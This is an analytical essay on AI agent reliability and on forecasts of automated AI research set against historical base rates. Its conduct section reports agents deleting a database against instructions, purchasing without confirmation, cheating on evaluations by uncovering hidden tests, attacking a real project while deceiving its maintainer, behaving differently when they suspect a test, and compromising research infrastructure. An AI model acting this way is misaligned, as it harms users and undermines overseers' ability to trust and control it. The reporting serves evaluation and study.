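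The newest model shows the same difference between kinds of work. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did so well in the training race. METR still thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit this summary before METR approved it, but Anthropic had little reason to add doubt about its own model's ability.

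### Measuring reliability separately from success

To measure reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and their co-workers at Princeton University defined twelve measures, grouped under four headings, and applied them to 15 models.

| Heading | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome, follow the same steps and cost about the same |
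| Robustness | How much accuracy falls when a tool fails, data arrive in a different format or the user rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm this could do |

Predictability matters most for deciding which work to leave unchecked. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right and states 80% confidence on each. Its confidence matches its success rate, but its user cannot tell which 20 results are wrong and must check all 100. A second agent also gets 80 right, but it states 100% confidence on 60 tasks, all of which are right, and 50% on the other 40, half of which are right. Its user can skip checking the 60. The first agent scores 0.84 and the second 0.90 on the study's main measure of predictability, which penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome.

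Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of new models, although accuracy had risen. Models from all the leading companies had similar scores. They singled out consistency and predictability as the areas most in need of research.

The finding is easy to misread because the researchers deliberately made their measures independent of accuracy. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect score of 1 for consistent outcomes. A new version that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, though users would prefer it. Similarly, an agent whose accuracy drops from 50% to 45% when users reword their requests gets a robustness score of 0.9, and so does one whose accuracy drops from 90% to 81%. The second agent fails on 19% of reworded requests, compared with 55% for the first.

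The study shows that the remaining failures of recent agents are nearly as hard to anticipate as earlier failures were, which is why people keep checking. It doesn't show that users meet as many failures as before. Its results predate the strongest models of late 2026.

The safety score has a different weakness. It is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity, then subtracting the result from 1. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25 and a serious one has a severity of 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of its tasks therefore gets 0.99, and so does one that commits serious violations in 1%. Few companies would regard the two as equally safe. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. They recommend treating safety as a limit that an agent must not cross,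 however well it does otherwise.

### Conduct

An agent can complete its task correctly and still do something along the way that its user would never have allowed. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. More capable agents don't necessarily avoid such unauthorized actions, and can make them harder to notice.

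When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions in one task to reveal the contents of hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

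OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's text, which makes this unflattering finding easier to believe. The finding also shows that a model can pass automatic checks without doing the work properly if it finds out what the hidden tests contain. A Lean proof is much less vulnerable because the statement to be proved is public, and knowing it in advance doesn't help a false proof pass the kernel.

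A more serious incident occurred in July, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. The institute reported no harm from this. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so the incident doesn't show how often ordinary users would see such behaviour. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

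In October the institute described its follow-up work in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. When they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful. So an employer can't tell how an agent will behave by asking it what is right.

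Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement could be partly real and partly a response to the test. Three thousand clean runs would therefore put an upper limit on the rate of misconduct only if the agent behaved the same way when it saw no sign of a test.

The risk of misconduct also affects whether a check is worth its cost. A wrong contract summary might cost a law firm $5,000. If the agent that writes the summaries can also send email and open every client's files, the possible loss depends far more on that access than on the value of a summary. The firm can reduce the possible loss by restricting the agent's access, even if it can't make the agent more trustworthy.

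OpenAI had to limit what its own researchers' agents could do. On 20 July it shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences and extended its monitoring.

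## Forecasts for 2027 and 2028 set against base rates

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so able to do all white-collar work.

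Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global emergencies, has moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). OpenAI announced its research intern in September and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic had earlier predicted AI of roughly this power by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* predicts that this will be clearly wrong by the middle of that year. Its own forecast for early 2027 was more modest, that AI would succeed more often than not at tasks that take an Anthropic engineer a full day. Models passed that level on METR's tests in 2026, but not inside OpenAI, where agents finished only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks unaided.

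These forecasts concern different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be reliable as well as capable, because no company would dismiss its researchers if somebody still had to check every result. But the definition depends on how a company would choose between AI alone and people alone. No company is likely to face that choice, so outsiders would have to guess. OpenAI will presumably judge its own target, as it did with the intern. The AI Futures Project's forecast is conditional on there being no slowdown, so it will be neither right nor wrong if the leading companies pause in 2027.

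### How the dates moved after *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described AI that outdoes the best human programmers in March 2027 and leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any person, later that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. The most likely year can fall well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* placed the scenario at roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

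Two of the authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, then moved their medians later, and afterwards earlier. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the figures up to January 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives those for August.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
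| April 2025 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | The same | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | The same | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of one by June 2027. In November, he thought AI was more likely than not to replace researchers by December 2027. Replacing researchers is the harder milestone, so his forecast changed more than it appears from the dates alone.

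Much of the movement in both directions came from uncertainty about how much AI speeds up AI research before it can do all of it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because of a lower estimate of this speed-up. By April 2026, other evidence had moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic that November was far larger than the group had expected.

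Kokotajlo has returned to the date he held from December 2022 to January 2025. In 2018 his forecasts implied a median of around 2070. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, when he discounted early dates because he thought people drawn to AI safety were biased towards them. He moved to 2050 the next year after badly underestimating progress on two tests. A forecaster who uses all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Both men spent several years revising mostly towards earlier dates, which suggests they reacted too little to each piece of news. Their later revisions went both ways, so the earlier pattern doesn't mean 2027 is still too late.

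Progress has been somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. In August the group's estimate was 70 to 90%. At those speeds, the superhuman programmer that the scenario predicted for March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028. Revenue, however, has grown faster than predicted. In the scenario, the leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

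### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The main measure, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI), was based mostly on verifiable tasks.

A chart in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, shows the index rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, a 1.9-fold acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But when METR analysed the tests in other ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and the low end would mean hardly any acceleration.

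Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models had been improving relatively slowly before October 2025, which makes their later pace look more exceptional. Anthropic may also have tuned its models to these tests. METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times. AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly, which leaves out the restriction to well-specified tasks.

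AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate. METR guessed that it was perhaps 80% as of October 2026, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. In informal polls, some of them put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, but METR gave those polls little weight. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

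Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers with full access might disagree on a number.

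Progress can also accelerate without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models can't easily explain the newer rise, because METR's comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes the first of them. But another improvement of the same kind, devised by people, could explain it.

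METR reported that AI systems at Anthropic had yet to carry out major, high-impact training work independently. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

### From an acceleration to a date

If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Lifland and colleagues use this figure in their November forecast. The same calculation gives 1.3 for the 1.4-fold acceleration that METR found after including other companies, and 2.6 for a threefold acceleration.

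In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have raised the pace to 1.7 times by November. Either the model or METR's estimate could be wrong. Suppose METR would produce an estimate this high 70% of the time if the true figure were at least 1.7, and 10% of the time if it were lower. Starting from 4%, the chance that the true figure is at least 1.7 rises only to about 23%. The group decided that the model was wrong. That is defensible, since the model relied on many guesses about unmeasured quantities, but the group reached no firm conclusion about why it was wrong.

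The group then used several methods to estimate when the acceleration would lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher. Extending recent progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own record of how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to simulated futures that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

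The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because most of the methods share data from Anthropic. The February date also comes from simulations in which AI typically had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Research taste is skill in choosing experiments, the part of research at which agents have done worst. Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method and the two rejected research projects both suggest that AI's research taste is below that level, which would make the date later.

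A simpler calculation from August makes it easy to see what drives such dates. It starts with how many times faster AI makes programmers and subtracts one, so that a result of zero means no help. Kokotajlo's estimate was a twofold speed-up, an excess of 1, which would double every five months until the speed-up reached 20 and the excess reached 19. The wait is

5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

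which put an Automated Coder in May 2028. If AI had been making programmers only 1.2 times faster, the upper end of the range from METR's second trial, the excess would have been 0.2 and the wait nearly 33 months, until May 2029. If the true speed-up was twofold but the excess was doubling every three and a half months, the date would be November 2027. Each version assumes that the excess keeps doubling at the same rate until it reaches 19, which means growing 19-fold from an excess of 1 and 95-fold from an excess of 0.2.

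The speed-up matters just as much after coding is automated. In its *Takeoff Forecast* for *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project estimated that humans alone would probably need about four years to get from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman researcher, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. It expected AI at that stage to speed up progress fivefold, which would shorten four years to less than ten months. At 1.7 times the human pace, the same step would take 28 months.

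### Six earlier promises

All of these methods rely on details of the technology, which a base rate leaves out. The six promises below each set a date, now past, by which machines would do, without supervision, work that people train for.

| Promise | First expert-level result | Promised date | First unsupervised service | Extent in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important new theorems (Simon, 1957) | 1996 at the earliest | 1967 | Immediate, if a computer checks the proof | Hundreds of open problems solved |
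| Any human work (Simon, 1960) | None by the deadline | 1980 | None | Not reached |
| A third of the US army's ground combat vehicles (Congress, 2000) | None by the deadline | 2015 | None on this scale | Far below a third |
| Taxi driving (Brin, 2012) | 2015, if one passenger's ride counts | 2017 | October 2020 | 15 US cities |
| Reading scans (Hinton, 2016) | 2017, for pneumonia on X-rays | 2021 | 2022, for some normal chest X-rays | A few kinds of normal scan |
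| Most programming (Schmidt, 2025) | Arguably 2026 | 2026 | None for whole jobs | People still review most code |

None of the six forecasts came true on time. Simon's failed because machines lacked the ability. For taxis and scans, machines reached expert level on part of the job before the deadline or soon after the forecast, and most of the delay came afterwards.

The deployment lag ranges from almost nothing to several decades. A computer-checked proof is usable the day it passes. Diabetic eye screening took about 16 months to go from a specialist-level result to authorisation for unsupervised use, while driverless taxis and automated chest X-ray reading each took about five years to reach a first service. In the longest case, MYCIN matched specialists at choosing antibiotics in 1979, and 47 years later no hospital lets software start such a treatment unsupervised. The medical figures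 are minimums because routine use may come later than permission.

The table leaves out promises about supervised use, some of which came true. DEC's order-checking program met McDermott's target of 75%, and OpenAI says it met its goal for a research intern. The table also includes only famous promises, so it probably omits others that came true.

### Laplace's rule

Six failures out of six are compatible with a true success rate as high as 39%. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple estimate for small samples. If s of n past cases succeeded, the chance that the next one will is

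(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before seeing any cases. It amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so six cases with no successes give an estimate of 1/8, or 12.5%.

That is only a starting point for a 2027 forecast, because there is now evidence that earlier forecasters did not have. How much this evidence should change the probability depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the forecast is true than if it is false. Suppose the chance of seeing both an acceleration like Anthropic's and agents that can complete week-long tasks is 80% if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, and 16% otherwise. The evidence is then five times as likely if the forecast is true. A probability of 1/8 means odds of 1 to 7. Multiplying by five gives odds of 5 to 7, a probability of 5/12,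 or about 42%.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the factor of five. A factor of two would give 22%, and a factor of ten would give 59%. Five may be too high for a date as specific as 2027. The forecast would be false if AI research stayed in human hands for decades, but also if automation arrived in 2030. Today's evidence counts strongly against the first possibility, but December 2026 would probably look much the same whether automation was coming in 2027 or 2030.

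### How the answer changes with the class

Narrowing the class to software work raises the starting probability. Industry leaders made four promises about AI programmers and researchers that were clear enough to score. Zuckerberg, Amodei and Schmidt missed their deadlines, and OpenAI met its deadline. Laplace's rule gives 2/6, or 33%, and updating on the same evidence raises the estimate to 71%.

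| Reference class | Came true on time | Laplace's rule | After evidence five times likelier if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises of unsupervised expert work | 0 of 6 | 13% | 42% |
| Industry promises about programmers and researchers, without OpenAI's intern | 0 of 3 | 20% | 56% |
| AI Forecast Ledger's settled forecasts | 1 of 5 | 29% | 67% |
| Industry promises, with OpenAI's intern | 1 of 4 | 33% | 71% |
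| Software and mathematics milestones from the researcher surveys | 4 of 4 | 83% | 96% |

OpenAI's intern forecast alone moves the result from 56% to 71%, and OpenAI judged that forecast itself. A different judge can change the result by a similar amount. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) scores some of the most prominent public forecasts and counts only one as a success, the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It counts Altman's prediction that agents might join the workforce in 2025 as a failure, but the prediction was worded so loosely that it arguably succeeded. Counting it as a success would raise the result from 67% to 79%.

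The highest figure comes from milestones such as writing simple Python programs and matching the best Putnam contestants, all of which AI reached before the dates the surveyed researchers had forecast. These milestones are a poor guide to when a company could dismiss its researchers, because most can be checked automatically and all were about what machines could do on at least some attempts. Relying on them also counts the same evidence twice, since the progress that met those milestones is a large part of the reason to expect more progress now.

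The choice of reference class therefore matters more than the formula. People who disagree about 2027 mostly disagree about whether AI research resembles the work in the first row or the last.

### The case for slow deployment

Rodney Brooks thinks forecasters go wrong by confusing several speeds of change. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates them:

- A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years, and sometimes much longer, to become a solid laboratory demonstration. After that, improvements may come every six months or so.
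- Hype can spread within months. Advertisements for AI agents went from none in mid-2025 to covering San Francisco's buses.
- Getting from a well-engineered product to mass adoption typically takes 20 years or more, even for software.
- Reshaping the economy takes more than 50 years of use at large scale.

On this view, people see improvements every six months and so expect the later stages to go equally fast. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and he first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. When he wrote, Waymo's service was still small compared with the number of cars in San Francisco.

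When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, Brooks replied that people in every earlier boom had also thought their time was different, and that only the wish to be special supported the idea. That is a good reason to start from the historical record, but it doesn't justify ignoring new evidence. A forecaster who accepted no evidence that a case was different would keep predicting slow change even while fast change was happening.

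The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give a more detailed explanation of the delay in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Kapoor later worked on the study of agent reliability. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish advances in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from adoption, which can go only as fast as people and institutions change how they work. Electric motors, for example, did little for factories for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings and the flow of work around them.

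Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, partly because products often do worse in use than in testing. For example, a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers tested it in a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI. If they are right, people will keep some of the work even where a machine does the central task better, as radiologists have.

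Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against some current forecasts than others. An AI company could automate its research in 2027 while hospitals, courts and factories took decades to change. That would fit their essay's account of adoption, though they doubt that faster progress in the laboratory would quickly have effects elsewhere. Their argument is a strong reason not to treat a forecast that AI will be able to do all white-collar work as a forecast that it will be doing that work soon afterwards.

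### The case for a faster class

Copying software costs almost nothing. Waymo has to buy, equip and clean every taxi, but an AI company that trains a good AI researcher can run thousands of copies as soon as it has the chips. Brooks grants that copying is free, but says adoption is slow because businesses don't want to change how they work. His main example is Linux, a free operating system begun in 1991 and adopted by Microsoft in 2012. But that is how long Linux took to win over a leading competitor, and useful adoption came much earlier.

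Language models have spread faster than Brooks's 20 years would suggest. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two had reached $100 billion by July, Todd reports. However, customers still check most of what they are paying for, and people used AI on only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, though this was above a typical forecast of 4%.

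AI companies can also adopt their own systems without waiting for anyone else, because they need no regulator's permission to let an agent run an experiment and they own the computers and the results. Anthropic reports that the amount of code its engineers merged was steady from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 when models began working on their own for longer. Both increases came within months of the change in ability.

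The closest precedent is DEC, which also owned the whole process and began using its order-checking program within months of the expert test. But this is only one case, and supervisors checked the program's output at first. AI companies have similar reasons to keep checking. A subtle flaw in a large training run could waste months of work, and OpenAI has already had to restrict its own agents.

The recent record of forecasts also favours the faster class. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems in September 2026, and a computer-checked proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, followed in November. Todd, who had written in March 2025 that very powerful AI might well come by 2030, expected AI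 to score 97% on the FrontierMath test in 2030 and gave it a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. AI reached 94% on FrontierMath in September 2026.

Todd found that company leaders were the main group to predict progress too early, and only slightly. He suggests that what they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. Stretching OpenAI's timetable from September 2026 in the same way would put its automated researcher between March 2028 and March 2031. But his rule comes from short forecasts over 18 months of unusually fast progress, and the leaders' promises about unsupervised work were less accurate than the rule implies.

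Good forecasts of test scores don't establish when AI will match humans either. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and still disagree about the timing, because one of them thinks scores are a poor guide to real work. It identifies this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize.

The strongest reason to treat AI research separately is that AI can speed up its own development, which software for reading X-rays never did. A model can help train its successor, and the successor can help more. If METR is right about Anthropic, this has already begun.

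The loop could still run slowly. Ideas may get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and ten thousand AI researchers would have to share the chips needed for experiments, as human researchers do. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year. That makes a 2027 date harder to dismiss, but AI that speeds up tasks with clear answers may not speed up the work of choosing what to study.

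The narrower reference class therefore fits work inside AI companies better than the record of taxis and hospitals does, though most of the few cases in it missed their original dates. The broader class fits unsupervised work elsewhere better, because the delays in it came largely from regulation, liability and rare exceptions, which faster research at Anthropic would not directly remove.

### Davidson's formal version

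Tom Davidson tried to make this kind of reasoning more systematic in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He asked when someone should expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and as cheaply) if they knew only when research began and how much effort had gone into it, and ignored how impressive current systems look. Davidson called the result semi-informative because it uses some facts about the field but leaves out most.

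He treated each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a trial that could have succeeded. If f is the chance of success one would have given the first trial, and n trials have failed, the chance that at least one of the next m succeeds is

m / (1/f + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the special case in which f is 1/2 and m is 1. With six failures, the formula gives 1/(2 + 6), the same 1 in 8. Davidson rejected an f of 1/2 for artificial general intelligence, because nobody should have expected an even chance of success in the first year. He settled on values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, based on the record of other ambitious research goals.

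Seventy years have passed without success. At f = 1/300, the chance of success in 2027 or 2028 is 2/371, or about 0.5%. Raising that to an even chance would require evidence about 185 times more likely if the forecast were true than if it were false.

But a calendar year is an odd unit for a trial, since far more people worked on AI in 2026 than in 1960. Davidson also tried versions in which a trial is a given percentage increase in total research effort or in computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that total research effort has grown a thousandfold since 1956 and will double again by the end of 2028. If every 1% increase counts as a trial, there have been about 700 trials so far, with about 70 more to come. With f still at 1/300, the chance of success in 2027 or 2028 is about 7%. Evidence that is 14 times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false would raise that to an even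 chance.

Davidson combined several versions of his method and estimated about an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%. He wrote before the language-model boom and deliberately left out direct evidence, so he didn't intend the figure as a complete forecast. His method makes the reference-class dispute more precise but doesn't settle it. The estimated chance for 2027 and 2028 changes by a factor of about twelve depending on whether the unit is years or research effort, and the formula can't determine which unit is right.
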